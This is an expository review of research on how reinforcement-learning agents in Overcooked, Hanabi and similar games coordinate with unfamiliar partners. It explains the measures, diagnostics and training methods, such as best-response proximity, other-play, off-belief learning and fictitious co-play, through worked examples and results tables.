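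If two runs can exchange partners without loss, their similarity s is 1. In the first invented matrix, every pair of different runs has a similarity of 0.33, while in the second the values are either 1 or 0. The spectral clustering algorithm then treats the similarities as link strengths and divides the runs into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. It found three groups among agents trained for an Overcooked kitchen called Large Room. The researchers had varied the rewards during training to make these agents behave differently, so agents that differ only in seed might form fewer groups.

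Agents can score highly in cross-play without sharing a convention. Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four Hanabi agents each, in which every agent practised with the other members of its population. Pairs from the same population scored about 23.5 and mixed pairs about 20. When the researchers examined how the agents responded to hints, they found that the two populations used colour hints in very different ways. The mixed pairs still did well because the agents seldom gave colour hints, so their conflicting conventions rarely came up in play.

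### What a low score needs to be compared with

A weak replacement can easily be mistaken for a coordination failure. In another invented example, an intact team, A₁ and A₂, scores 200. The experimenter replaces A₂ first with B and then with C, and both new teams score 80.

| | Newcomer B | Newcomer C |
|---|---|---|
| Score with A₁ | 80 | 80 |
| Score with its own training partner | 200 | 85 |
| Highest score any partner reaches with it | 200 | 90 |

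Both swaps lower the team's score from 200 to 80, so an experimenter who recorded only that drop could not tell them apart. B is a competent cook whose way of working does not suit A₁, so its low score suggests a coordination failure. C is a poor cook. No team that included C has scored more than 90, and A₁ gets nearly as much out of it as any partner could.

The score of the newcomer, C, with its own training partner is the easiest of these checks, since it is already on the diagonal of the matrix. It can mislead, because that partner might have been the weak one. The highest score any partner reaches with C is a stricter check, but somebody has to find or train that partner.

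The experimenter should check the remaining member in the same way. Here the best response to A₁ must score at least 200, because A₂ scored 200 with it, so A₁ is not what limits the new teams' scores. When the remaining member is a scripted agent or a model of a human, there may be no intact team to provide such a score, and researchers then have to estimate it. *ConventionPlay* (2026) tests agents with partners whose abilities were deliberately limited. Many of these partners cannot reach the maximum score with anyone, so the paper compares results with the average of the best scores achievable with each partner.

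A₁'s score with a partner that stands still is also a useful baseline. Suppose it is 60. B and C then each add only 20 points. A newcomer that lowered the score to 40 would be doing harm, perhaps by blocking the way to the pots. The idle-partner score can be lower than what one capable cook could earn alone, because a self-play agent may wait for help that never comes, as Carroll and colleagues' agent did. A low idle-partner score may therefore reflect reliance on the partner rather than a lack of skill.

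*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scores a model's teamwork only on tasks that the model has passed alone, so that a failure in a team is less likely to come from a lack of skill. As a baseline, it also pairs each model with a scripted teammate that behaves well. Models of different ability are scored on different sets of tasks, and stronger models probably face harder ones, which makes their averages difficult to compare. The method also cannot be used on tasks that require cooperation, such as Forced Coordination, which no cook could pass alone.

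Finally, the 80 points come from one pairing of runs. If A₁ and B play another thousand games, the experimenter will know their average more precisely, but will need more training runs to learn whether other agents trained the same way would do better. In Counter Circuit, where the results of mixed pairs varied widely, an experimenter with only two runs could have concluded either that a swap doesn't lower the score or that it ruins it.

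### Best-response proximity

Wang and colleagues build the comparison with the best response into the score itself. Their measure, best-response proximity (BR-Prox), divides the score of the agent under test by the best score that an agent trained for the same partner can reach. For an agent π and a partner p, it is

J(π, p) / J(BR(p), p)

where BR(p) is the best response to p. A value of 1 means that the agent gets as much out of the partner as a specialist does. In larger teams, p stands for a group of partners.

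Dividing each score by the best possible score with that partner keeps partners who allow high scores from dominating the average. Suppose the best possible score is 200 with one partner and 40 with another. An agent that scores 100 and 40 has a mean of 70, and so does one that scores 140 and 0. The first agent's proximities are 0.5 and 1, which average 0.75, while the second agent's are 0.7 and 0, which average 0.35.

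Wang and colleagues' final figure is the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results. This makes comparisons between methods steadier, but it is a questionable choice for studying collapses. With 20 test partners, an agent's five lowest scores could all drop to zero without changing the interquartile mean. The researchers also recommend showing the range of the middle half of the results, which can hide the same five failures, so the lowest scores need to be reported as well.

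They checked their evaluation against people using games from 145 participants, who each played with seven agents in two kitchens. They ranked five training methods by their results with people, then compared this ranking with the rankings from three kinds of artificial partner. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

| Artificial partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
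|---|---|---|
| Partners with varied preferences, chosen by the toolkit | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Models that imitate humans | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90, so small differences in the table mean little. The result for self-play partners in Counter Circuit is more serious, because the methods that ranked first and fourth with people trade places. The three rows differ in their partners, so the table supports the toolkit's choice of partners more than the proximity formula.

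The toolkit's test may favor Hidden-Utility Self-Play, one of the five methods, because it trains agents with partners made in much the same way as the test partners. In Counter Circuit, it came first with those partners, but it also came first with people, so the similarity can hardly be the whole explanation.

The benchmark also showed that some kitchens are poor tests. In Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, the methods scored much alike, and even ordinary self-play did well. The methods differed more in kitchens where the cooks had to interact more often, and in versions with several recipes. Gessler and colleagues' mixed pairs had lost 31 per cent of their score in Forced Coordination, so the results differ somewhat on how hard it is to change partners there, but the two evaluations used different partners and reference scores.

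Wang and colleagues also split the test partners at the median of their self-play scores. Agents came closer to the best response with the weaker half, and training with a larger population of partners helped less with the stronger half. The researchers suspect that the training populations contained too few varied experts. Raw scores might not have shown this weakness, since a team with a strong partner may score more points but fall further short of the best score possible with that partner.

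The measure is especially useful where the highest possible score is unknown. In a football simulation, three attackers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. Teams with a self-play agent averaged 0.09 goals per attempt, and teams with the two best methods averaged 0.40. The corresponding proximities were 0.20 and about 0.8, which implies that even specialists scored only about once in two attempts, so 0.40 is a better result than it looks on its own. The six methods designed for unfamiliar partners ranged from 0.66 to 0.81 in proximity, but the confidence intervals of the top five overlapped so much that their order is uncertain.

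### When the best response is underestimated

Proximity is only as reliable as the estimate of the best response, and finding a true best response is usually impractical in large games. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, provides test partners for Overcooked, Hanabi and a foraging game, each with an estimated best score. For most partners, its developers obtained the estimate in two steps:

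1. They trained a new agent from scratch with that partner alone, for 10 million timesteps.
2. They paired every partner with every agent trained in this way and took the highest score reached with each partner.

The second step already allows for the possibility that an agent trained for one partner does better with another. Even so, when the developers later tested agents trained with many different partners, some scored higher than the supposed best response, despite never having practised with the partner used in the test.

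*JaxAHT* attributes this to what agents learn from varied partners. A single partner may be hard to learn from, especially for a beginner, while an agent that has practised with many others already has useful skills. The amount of training may also have mattered. The specialists trained for 10 million timesteps and the agents in the later benchmark for at least 30 million, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

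If the estimated best score is too low, the proximity comes out too high. For example, if the true best score with a partner is 200 but the estimate is 150, an agent that scores 120 has a proximity of 0.80 instead of 0.60, and one that scores 180 has a proximity of 1.20, which should be impossible. If every estimate were too low by the same proportion, the ranking of agents would stay the same. But the errors are likely to be uneven because some partners are harder to learn from than others, and uneven errors can change the ranking. In this invented case, the true best score is 200 with both partners, but the experimenter estimates it at 100 for P and 200 for Q.

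| | Score with P | Score with Q | Mean proximity, true best scores | Mean proximity, estimated best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 100 | 120 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Agent Y | 60 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Agent Y is better, but the faulty estimate for P puts agent X ahead.

For its own benchmark, *JaxAHT* raises each estimated best score to the highest score that any agent had reached with the partner. This removes proximities above 1, but the new estimate is still only the best result so far. When somebody trains a stronger agent, the proximities of all earlier agents fall, although their play has not changed. Papers that report proximities should therefore also give the raw scores and the estimated best scores.

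With these corrected estimates, no training method did best on all five tasks. Fictitious co-play, a comparatively simple method from 2021, was among the three strongest overall. The developers tried up to 140 settings for each method on each task, and the choice of settings made a large difference to the scores. They also gave competing methods equal amounts of training, and they suggest that earlier comparisons may have controlled this less strictly. A newcomer's low score may therefore reflect poor tuning as well as its training method.

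Underestimating the best response's score in a substitution experiment makes coordination failures look smaller than they are. If a newcomer scores 80 with the remaining member and the estimated best score is 90, the newcomer seems to have done well, and the experimenter will blame the remaining member for the low result. But if the true best score is 200, most of the loss comes from the newcomer's failure to work with that member. When the remaining member comes from a trained team, the estimate should never be lower than the intact team's score, which limits this error.

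## Finding out why a team collapsed

In a kitchen where intact teams score 163, a mixed pair scores 59, but the scores do not show why the mixed pair does worse. Gessler and colleagues distinguish three causes. Training may have gone badly, so that an agent plays poorly with every partner. An agent may play well in familiar situations but fail in unfamiliar ones, which a new partner who moves differently or works at another pace can easily create. Or the two agents may follow incompatible conventions, like robots that swerve in different directions. Gessler and colleagues regard only this last cause as a "true coordination challenge".

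Each cause calls for a different check.

| Cause | What to try | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Poor training | Pair each agent with its own training partner and with the best partner available | One of the agents scores low here too |
| Unfamiliar situations | Restart the game where the mixed pair got stuck, with an intact team in its place | The intact team gets stuck as well |
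| Conflicting conventions | Restart it with each agent's intact team in turn, then compare how the agents respond to the same action | Both teams carry on, but the agents' responses differ |

The comparison scores from the previous section are usually enough to detect poor training. Unfamiliar situations and conflicting conventions are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the agents do well with their own partners.

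### Two guessing games with the same average

In the Button Game, which Gessler and colleagues designed, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. One of 2N light bulbs then comes on. Bob sees the bulb and names the animal, and the pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. If Alice presses button a, bulb 2a lights up for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. With three buttons, the possibilities are:

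| Alice presses | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Button 0 | Bulb 0 | Bulb 1 |
| Button 1 | Bulb 2 | Bulb 3 |
| Button 2 | Bulb 4 | Bulb 5 |

An even number always means a cat and an odd number always means a dog, whichever button Alice presses. Bob can therefore be right every time with any partner, without any prior agreement.

Agents trained in self-play still fail with strangers. Suppose Alice settles on button 1 during training. Bob learns that bulb 2 means a cat and bulb 3 a dog, but gets little or no practice with the other four bulbs. When a new Alice presses button 0, he can only guess. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs this way, and all ten did well until they changed partners. The researchers also trained a Bob with an Alice that pressed buttons at random. He learned what every bulb meant and scored perfectly in every pairing. Broader practice for Bob was enough to solve the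 problem without changing the Alices he met.

The Button Game adapts the Cat and Dog game from *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021). Here Alice has only one light, and nothing in the rules connects it to either animal. She can also give up some reward to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal himself, and either player can bail out for a small reward.

| Player | Action | Points for the pair |
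|---|---|---|
| Alice | Turn the light on or leave it off | 0 |
| Alice | Remove the barrier | −5 |
| Alice | Bail out, which ends the game | 1 |
| Bob | Name the right animal | 10 |
| Bob | Name the wrong animal | −10 |
| Bob | Bail out | 0.5 |

An intact team that shares a code earns the full 10 points whichever animal "light on" stands for. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from ten self-play runs, about half of the pairs had matching codes and earned 10 points, while the rest lost 10, so the average was close to zero. In the Button Game, a Bob who guesses at unfamiliar bulbs also averages zero, so the collapse looks the same in both games if only average scores are compared.

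Training with more Alices would not help Bob here. Suppose that half of all Alices use each code. When the light is on, a cat and a dog are equally likely, so any guess earns an average of ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0, and Bob does best to bail out for 0.5.

Alice has a better option. If she removes the barrier, Bob can name the animal correctly, and the pair earns −5 + 10 = 5. Let q be the probability that Bob shares her code. If he acts on the light, signalling is worth

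10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

which is more than 5 only if q is above 0.75. Between strangers from self-play, q is about 0.5, so Alice should remove the barrier. She gives up half of what an intact team earns in exchange for a result that does not depend on a shared code. Off-belief learning, a training method that prevents agents from relying on arbitrary codes, produced agents that did this and earned 5 points with partners old and new. (Many language models signal anyway, as *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports.)

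Removing the barrier is safe only if Bob knows what to do when he sees the animal. If he has learned only about the light, he might still give the wrong answer, so poor state coverage can make even the solution to a conflict between codes fail.

### Testing one agent in a chosen situation

An experimenter can't list every situation in Overcooked, but can put an agent in a particular one and watch what it does. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* borrows this idea from software engineering, where programmers write small "unit tests" for cases that might break a program. Each test sets up a kitchen in which the right action is obvious to a person, then checks whether the agent takes it within a time limit.

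In some tests, the right action hardly depends on the partner. The agent may need a dish that is lying on a counter, or be holding an object it has no use for. In others, the agent has to respond to what the partner does, perhaps by making way for a cook who insists on delivering a soup. A few also require memory, because the agent can tell that its partner has stopped playing only by noticing that it hasn't moved for a while.

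Tests that do not depend on the partner are useful for diagnosis because a clash of conventions cannot explain a failure such as ignoring a dish the agent needs. None of the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65 per cent on the whole set of tests. A hand-designed planning agent passed 86 per cent of the tests of unfamiliar situations and 95 per cent of those that depended on the partner but not on memory, so the tests were not unreasonably hard. Each test has several versions because a trained agent may pass or fail depending on details that should not matter, such as which counter an object is on.

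They also found that agents trained in more varied situations did better on the tests but earned a lower average reward, so anyone judging them by reward alone would have rejected the change.

Gessler and colleagues saw similar failures when they played with published Overcooked agents. In Cramped Room, they left plates on several counters, as a human player might easily do. The agents stood in a corner or kept picking up an onion and putting it down, although they could carry out every step of making a soup. In the researchers' own experiments, self-play agents in this kitchen scored only two points lower with new partners. A small SP-XP gap is therefore weak evidence of good state coverage, because independently trained agents may play so similarly that they never put one another in unfamiliar situations.

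### Widening the starting situations in Overcooked

To measure how much of the SP-XP gap comes from unfamiliar situations, Gessler and colleagues trained two sets of ten agents for each kitchen. One set learned by ordinary self-play, starting every game from the usual positions. For the other set, they added a shared stock of starting situations:

1. Let the ten agents play a number of games in every pairing.
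2. Save every tenth state of these games, including where the cooks are, what they are holding and what is in the pots.
3. Train each agent in self-play, starting each game from a randomly chosen saved state.
4. Empty the stock and return to step 1, for ten rounds in all.

Both sets trained for the same total number of timesteps. The agents in the second set started from situations that strangers had created, but each continued the game with a copy of itself, so it never practised with a different agent. Training on these situations should have closed the gap if unfamiliar situations caused it, but made little difference if the cause was conflicting conventions.

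The researchers then tested every pairing within each set over 500 games.

| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Ordinary: gap | Added states: self-play | Added states: cross-play | Added states: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
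| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

(The last gap in the Forced Coordination row is 8 rather than 7, presumably because of rounding.)

The gap was almost zero in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages from the start, probably because these kitchens have few high-scoring strategies. In the other three kitchens, it fell by 47 to 60 points. Complete failures also disappeared. In Forced Coordination, some mixed pairs from ordinary self-play had averaged less than one delivery per game, but every pair trained with the added states did well. The standard deviation of cross-play scores there fell from 70 to 21.

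Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap in Overcooked comes mostly from poor state coverage, and that the game is therefore unsuitable for measuring zero-shot coordination. If they are right, much of the earlier Overcooked research on coordination may really have measured how well agents cope with unfamiliar situations.

### How far the explanation goes

The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the added states closed 87 per cent of the gap. The intact teams' score hardly changed, so the mixed pairs did not improve merely because all the agents had become better at cooking. The added states closed 58 per cent of the gap in Counter Circuit but only 40 per cent in Coordination Ring, so "mostly" is too strong for the latter.

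However, mixed pairs improved more in both kitchens than the gap suggests, because the intact teams got better too. Mixed pairs' scores rose from 45 to 74 per cent of the intact teams' score in Coordination Ring, and from 36 to 76 per cent in Counter Circuit. With the added states, mixed pairs in Coordination Ring averaged 198, not far below the original intact teams' 214.

Unequal skill may account for part of the 71 points that remain in Coordination Ring. About half of the agents trained with added states scored about the same as before with their own partners, while others found faster ways to work and scored around 300. Suppose that five agents score 220 in self-play and five score 310, and that a mixed pair works only as fast as its slower member. The self-play average is 265. Of the 90 mixed pairings, 20 contain two fast agents and score 310. The other 70 score 220, so the average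 for mixed pairings is 240. The gap would be 25 points even if the cooks never misunderstood each other.

Some of the rest probably comes from conventions, such as which way to walk round the ring. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, an agent trained to discover several ways of playing and to work with all of them. When it played Coordination Ring with people, it met 5,000 situations, of which 2,349 fitted one particular convention with a probability above 50 per cent. The convention that ordinary self-play produces handled only about half of these well, and no participant followed a single convention throughout. People evidently play this kitchen in several ways, but the figures do not measure how many points a team would lose if its members followed conflicting conventions.

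Another problem is that the shared stock of states came from games between the same agents that the researchers later tested together. The agents were therefore prepared for the kinds of situation that arise when they play with each other, but they might still play badly with an agent from outside the group.

The stock of saved states may also have made the agents more alike. Suppose seven of the ten start out walking clockwise. Most saved states will have cooks and onions in places that suit clockwise play. The other three agents will start many of their games from these states and may change direction. The gap would then shrink because the ten agents had come to agree, without any having learned to deal with a partner who walks the other way. Gessler and colleagues argue that their agents could not form shared conventions because no two trained together. Training apart does prevent agents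 from learning directly from each other, but the saved states still reflect the other agents' habits.

One way to find out is to train two groups of ten agents, each with its own stock, and then pair agents from different groups. If these pairs did much worse than mixed pairs within a group, the shared stock probably produced habits specific to each group. A simpler check would be to record which way each agent walks before and after training.

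Gessler and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect few convention problems in Overcooked. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so each can always work out a good joint plan from the current situation. They fail only if they choose plans that clash immediately.

In some games, a team can collapse just because its agents learned different conventions in training. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, tested four agents that start in the middle of a 5 by 5 grid and have to reach four different goals. Each agent observes the full state. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, and separate training runs can settle on different assignments. Intact teams scored 990, but teams that mixed agents from different runs (cross-play) averaged 77.

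Kang and colleagues attribute the collapse to incompatible assignments, but poor state coverage may have made it worse. An agent can see that another agent is heading for its goal and could turn towards a free one. In self-play it hardly ever has to, because its teammates leave its goal alone. When all agents see everything and have time to react, the two causes are hard to separate, because incompatible assignments put an agent in an unfamiliar situation, and more practice in such situations might help it recover. Kang and colleagues raised the cross-play score to 957 with a training method that exposed agents to partners with other habits.

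### Hidden recipes in OvercookedV2

To make coordination matter more, Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2, a new version of the game in which the cooks do not share all their information. In their experiments, a cook saw only two squares in each direction and started in a random position. Each of the two possible recipes used three units of one ingredient, and only one cook had access to the indicator showing which to prepare. A correct delivery earned 20 points, and a wrong one lost 20. Without the penalty, a cook could have ignored its partner and served the two dishes in turn.

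The new kitchens come in three types, each with a simple and a larger layout:

- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can signal in any way it likes or pay to press a button that shows its partner the recipe. This is an extended version of the Cat and Dog game.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, the cooks have no such button, but they learn whether each delivery was correct, so strangers can settle on a code during play.
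- In Demo Cook, they have neither the button nor this feedback. The uninformed cook has to infer the recipe from what its partner does.

Gessler and colleagues again compared ordinary self-play with training from added states. Intact teams trained by ordinary self-play scored between 145 and 194 points. The table gives the results for strangers.

| Layout | Ordinary: cross-play | Ordinary: gap | Added states: cross-play | Added states: gap |
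|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | 210 | −17 | 176 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | 175 | −16 | 183 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | 220 | −55 | 230 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | 220 | −12 | 142 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 138 | 112 | 54 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 140 | 60 | 138 |

Many of these mixed pairs scored below zero, which is what two cooks who never move would score. An average of −81 means about four more wrong deliveries than right ones per game. The cooks could still prepare and deliver soup, but they often made the wrong dish.

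In most layouts, the added states helped far less than in the original kitchens. The clearest apparent exception among the Test-Time Protocol layouts is the wide one, but its gap fell from 220 to 142 mostly because the intact teams' average dropped from 194 to 137. The cross-play score rose by only 18 points.

In the simple Demo Cook layout, the added states did raise the cross-play score, from 36 to 112. According to *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, the uninformed cook in this layout can work out the recipe from the ingredients its partner carries and puts in the pot. A partner who puts broccoli in the pot is probably making broccoli soup, but broccoli on a counter might mean anything. Agents may therefore need more practice at watching their partners rather than an agreed code. But the score rose by only 20 points in the larger Demo Cook layout, so a lack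 of practice cannot be the only cause of the collapse.

Gessler and colleagues take the results as proof that state coverage alone is not enough in OvercookedV2. But the experiment has a weakness that did not arise in the original kitchens, because the new agents have a memory. They need it to remember a recipe after walking away from the indicator, and it is blank at the start of every game. An agent that starts from a saved state sees the kitchen halfway through a game but remembers nothing of how it got that way, whereas in cross-play it may remember a long series of strange moves by its partner. The added states therefore gave agents more practice with unfamiliar kitchen states but not with unfamiliar histories, so some of the remaining gap may still be a problem of coverage.

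### Reading conventions from an agent's responses

Conventions can also be identified directly, by comparing what different agents do after the same action. In their work on other-play, Hu and colleagues had a Hanabi agent play 1,000 games with its own partner. For every type of hint, they counted how often each possible action came next. The results form a table of probabilities,

P(next action is x | partner's last action was y)

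with a row for each y and a column for each x. They made one table for the agent that did best in cross-play and another for the partner with which it did worst.

This is how they found the colour hint from the first section, which meant "discard" to one agent and "play" to the other. With invented percentages, the two rows for that hint might look like this:

| Response to the hint | First agent's intact team | Second agent's intact team |
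|---|---|---|
| Discard the first card | 90% | 5% |
| Play the second card | 5% | 85% |
| Anything else | 5% | 10% |

If the first agent gives the hint, it expects a harmless discard, but the second will probably play a card that does not fit and lose a life. If the second agent gives the hint, it expects the first to play a useful card, but the first keeps that card and discards another.

The tables are good evidence of a convention because they come from games between intact teams. Both agents are playing well in familiar situations, so neither poor training nor unfamiliarity can easily explain why they treat the hint so differently.

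These tables can still mislead, because they average over whole games. A hint may mean one thing early on and another near the end, so a team that mostly gives it late will have a different table from one that mostly gives it early, even if both follow the same rules. Showing both agents the same situation and comparing their choices is safer. A difference between the tables also doesn't prove that the difference lowered the score. The two Hanabi populations described in the previous section used colour hints very differently and still scored about 20 together, because they rarely gave such hints.

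Tables like these can also reveal conventions that a training method was supposed to prevent. Other-play shuffles the colours during training so that no single colour can acquire a private meaning. One of the resulting agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This rule is the same for every colour, so shuffling didn't remove it, and a partner that hadn't learned it would have no way to guess it.

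Another method, which Hu and colleagues used in *Off-Belief Learning*, needs only one team. They recorded what players knew about each card before playing it, based on the literal content of hints and on counting the visible cards. A player who confidently plays a card without knowing its colour or rank must be relying on something else, most likely a convention. Agents at the first level of off-belief learning, which give hints only their literal meaning, knew both colour and rank for more than 60 per cent of the cards they played. For about 28 per cent they knew only the rank, but the card was safe to play whatever its colour.

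These agents averaged 20.92 points with their own partners and 20.85 with strangers, so Hanabi players can do quite well without a private code. The mixed pairs of self-play agents averaged only 2.52. Lacking a useful code should have lowered their scores by only a few points, so they were probably also acting on hints they had misread, and perhaps getting into situations they could not handle.

Choosing which actions to put in a table is harder in Overcooked, where cooks act at every timestep and signal with ordinary objects. Gessler and colleagues instead watched replays of OvercookedV2 games and saw self-play agents place an ingredient on the middle counter to tell their partners which dish to make. When paired with a partner they hadn't trained with, some agents kept delivering the wrong dish, and others stopped working.

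Repeated wrong deliveries suggest that a cook has misread a signal. A cook that stands still is harder to diagnose, because it may be waiting for a signal its usual partner would have given, or it may never have seen such a kitchen. The experimenter can restart the game from that moment with the usual partner, leaving the cook's memory unchanged. If the usual partner gives a signal and the cook starts working again, it was probably waiting. If the cook still doesn't move while its partner works normally, the unfamiliar kitchen is the more likely cause.

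## Training agents that can work with a new partner

Methods for training more adaptable partners can also help explain why some teams collapsed when a partner was replaced. If agents are trained without a certain habit and still score as well with their own partners, but much better with strangers, the original teams did not need that habit, and it probably caused the collapse. If their score with their own partners falls, the original teams' success depended partly on the habit. Gessler and colleagues ran one such experiment by adding starting situations to training. The methods below change other things, such as the labels agents use, the partners they practise with and the amount of randomness in their actions.

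### Other-play

Other-play, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, stops agents from giving private meanings to things that the rules treat alike. It relies on the game's symmetries, which are changes that leave the task the same. For example, if a robot has to reach a goal in the middle of a room, flipping the room top to bottom and swapping the actions "up" and "down" doesn't change its task. In Hanabi, any reshuffling of the five colours is a symmetry, so there are 5! = 120 symmetries.

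Let φ(π₂) be the policy π₂ after the symmetry φ has changed its labels. Where self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), other-play maximises

E_φ [J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

which is the average score over all symmetries, with equal weight for each. Researchers can add this to any self-play method:

1. At the start of each game, draw a random relabelling for each player separately.
2. Translate everything a player sees into its own labels, and translate its actions back.
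3. Play the game and update the policies as in ordinary self-play.

In Hanabi, one player may then see red cards where its partner sees blue ones. A rule such as "a red hint means discard" would fail in most games, because the partner would usually see the hint as some other colour.

The proof that other-play suits strangers relies on the fact that relabelling both players in the same way doesn't change their score. For any second symmetry ψ, J(π₁, φ(π₂)) therefore equals J(ψ(π₁), ψφ(π₂)). As φ runs through all the symmetries, so does ψφ. The other-play score is thus what the players would earn on average if each picked its labels independently at random. Designers who share no labels are in this position whatever training method they choose, and other-play selects the policy that does best in it. In the lever game, for example, that policy picks the 0.9 lever.

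The argument covers only differences in labels. Two designers may still end up with different policies if those policies score equally well but are not relabelled versions of each other. This is how the rule that any colour hint means "play your fifth card" remained in one of Hu and colleagues' agents.

The table gives the average Hanabi scores for twelve agents per method, including those that also learned the card-prediction task described earlier.

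| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| Card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play closed 60 per cent of the gap and lowered the intact teams' scores by only 0.04 points. The original agents' private colour code had therefore contributed almost nothing to their success, although it badly hurt their scores when they changed partners.

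Card prediction closed 70 per cent of the gap without changing the labels. Hu and colleagues think predicting cards encourages agents to act on what they know about them. An agent that relies on the literal content of hints needs a code less. The percentages for the two changes add up to more than 100, so the changes must partly solve the same problem.

Other-play worked best with the smallest networks, whose agents coordinated almost perfectly with one another. Larger networks learned more varied strategies and had lower cross-play scores. They may have been able to learn more conventions that shuffling the colours does not rule out.

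Another limitation is that somebody has to specify the symmetries for the algorithm. This is easy for card colours but harder in a kitchen, where walking clockwise and anticlockwise are mirror images only if the layout is symmetrical.

### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced a year later, also rules out codes that have nothing to do with labels. During training, an agent treats everything that has happened so far as the work of players who acted at random, but expects sensible play from now on. The first level of training repeats three steps:

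1. From what the agent has seen, estimate how likely each hidden situation would be if all earlier moves had been random.
2. Draw one of these situations and continue the game from there, with both players using the policy under training.
3. Make the actions that turned out well in these continuations more likely.

In the Cat and Dog game, an Alice who acts at random is as likely to turn the light on for a cat as for a dog. Bob therefore learns nothing from the light, and his best choice is to bail out for 0.5 points. Alice removes the barrier because that earns 5 points, while signalling with the light would earn the pair only 0.5 and bailing out herself would earn 1.

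Agents trained at the second level assume that first-level agents made the earlier moves. In Hanabi, a first-level agent tends to give hints that help its partner play a card, so a second-level agent can infer more from a hint than its literal content. This brings conventions back, but every training run starts from the same random player and adds them in the same order, so agents from separate runs should arrive at similar ones.

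First-level agents averaged about 20.9 points with both familiar and unfamiliar partners. Fourth-level agents averaged 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play, according to Forkel and Foerster's *Entropy is all you need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi* (2025). Conventions therefore add about three points to a Hanabi team's score, but they do not have to be unique to that team. Much of an intact team's success can come from habits that any agent trained the same way would share.

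Training agents in levels is not enough by itself to make them work well with a new partner. The Hanabi agents that Hu and colleagues had earlier trained this way averaged only 7.22 points in self-play and 2.04 in cross-play by the fifth level.

Off-belief learning needs a good estimate of the hidden information, which requires a separately trained model in a game as large as Hanabi. It also helps little in games where nothing is hidden. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* argues that a related method cannot help in Overcooked, because both cooks see the whole kitchen and there is nothing to reinterpret.

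### Fictitious co-play

Another approach is to let self-play agents keep their habits and prepare a newcomer to deal with them. Strouse, McKee and colleagues, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, did this in 2021 with a method they call fictitious co-play:

1. Train 32 agents in self-play, each from a different seed.
2. Save three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained.
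3. Stop training these 96 partners, and train a new agent to score as highly as possible with partners drawn from them at random.

Partners trained from different seeds follow different conventions, and their earlier versions stand in for less skilled partners. Saving these earlier versions requires no extra training. Because the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them. Population play, an older method, trains a group of agents together, and those agents tend to become alike.

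Strouse and colleagues tested which kind of variety mattered by removing the earlier versions from the partner population. In a further test, they varied the partners' network designs instead. The table gives the average number of soups per 540-timestep game across the five Overcooked kitchens.

| Test partner | All three versions | Fully trained only | Fully trained only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
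| Model that imitates humans | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents, new to the newcomer | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents, new to the newcomer | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

When the newcomer trained without the weaker partners, it delivered fewer than half as many soups with the model of a human. It had still practised with 32 skilled agents, each free to form its own conventions, which should have prepared it well if conflicting conventions were the main cause of failure in these kitchens. The result fits Gessler and colleagues' view that unfamiliar situations cause most of the failures there, since weak partners create such situations by leaving objects in odd places and standing in the way. But the varied test partners also included agents at different stages of training, so part of the advantage of training with weaker partners may come from practising with partners like those in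 the test.

Exposure to other habits can also help where conventions do clash, as Kang and colleagues' state blocking did in the four-goal game.

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. Pairs that included the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups on average (p < 0.001 for each comparison), and people preferred it to every other agent. Like people, it used the two cooking pots almost equally, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one. It also moved about more than the others in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that it got stuck behind people less often.

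Fictitious co-play beat an agent that had trained with a model imitating people, even when the test partner was another such model. But the researchers had recorded only five human games per kitchen and trained the practice partner on half of that data, so this is weak evidence against using human data in general.

Fictitious co-play depends on a training population that includes partners similar enough to those the agent will meet. Strouse and colleagues warn that complex games might need an unrealistically large population. In Dizdarević and colleagues' Hanabi test, fictitious co-play did much worse than off-belief learning when paired with human proxies in two-player games. Hanabi allows so many possible conventions that the training population may not have included the ones human players use.

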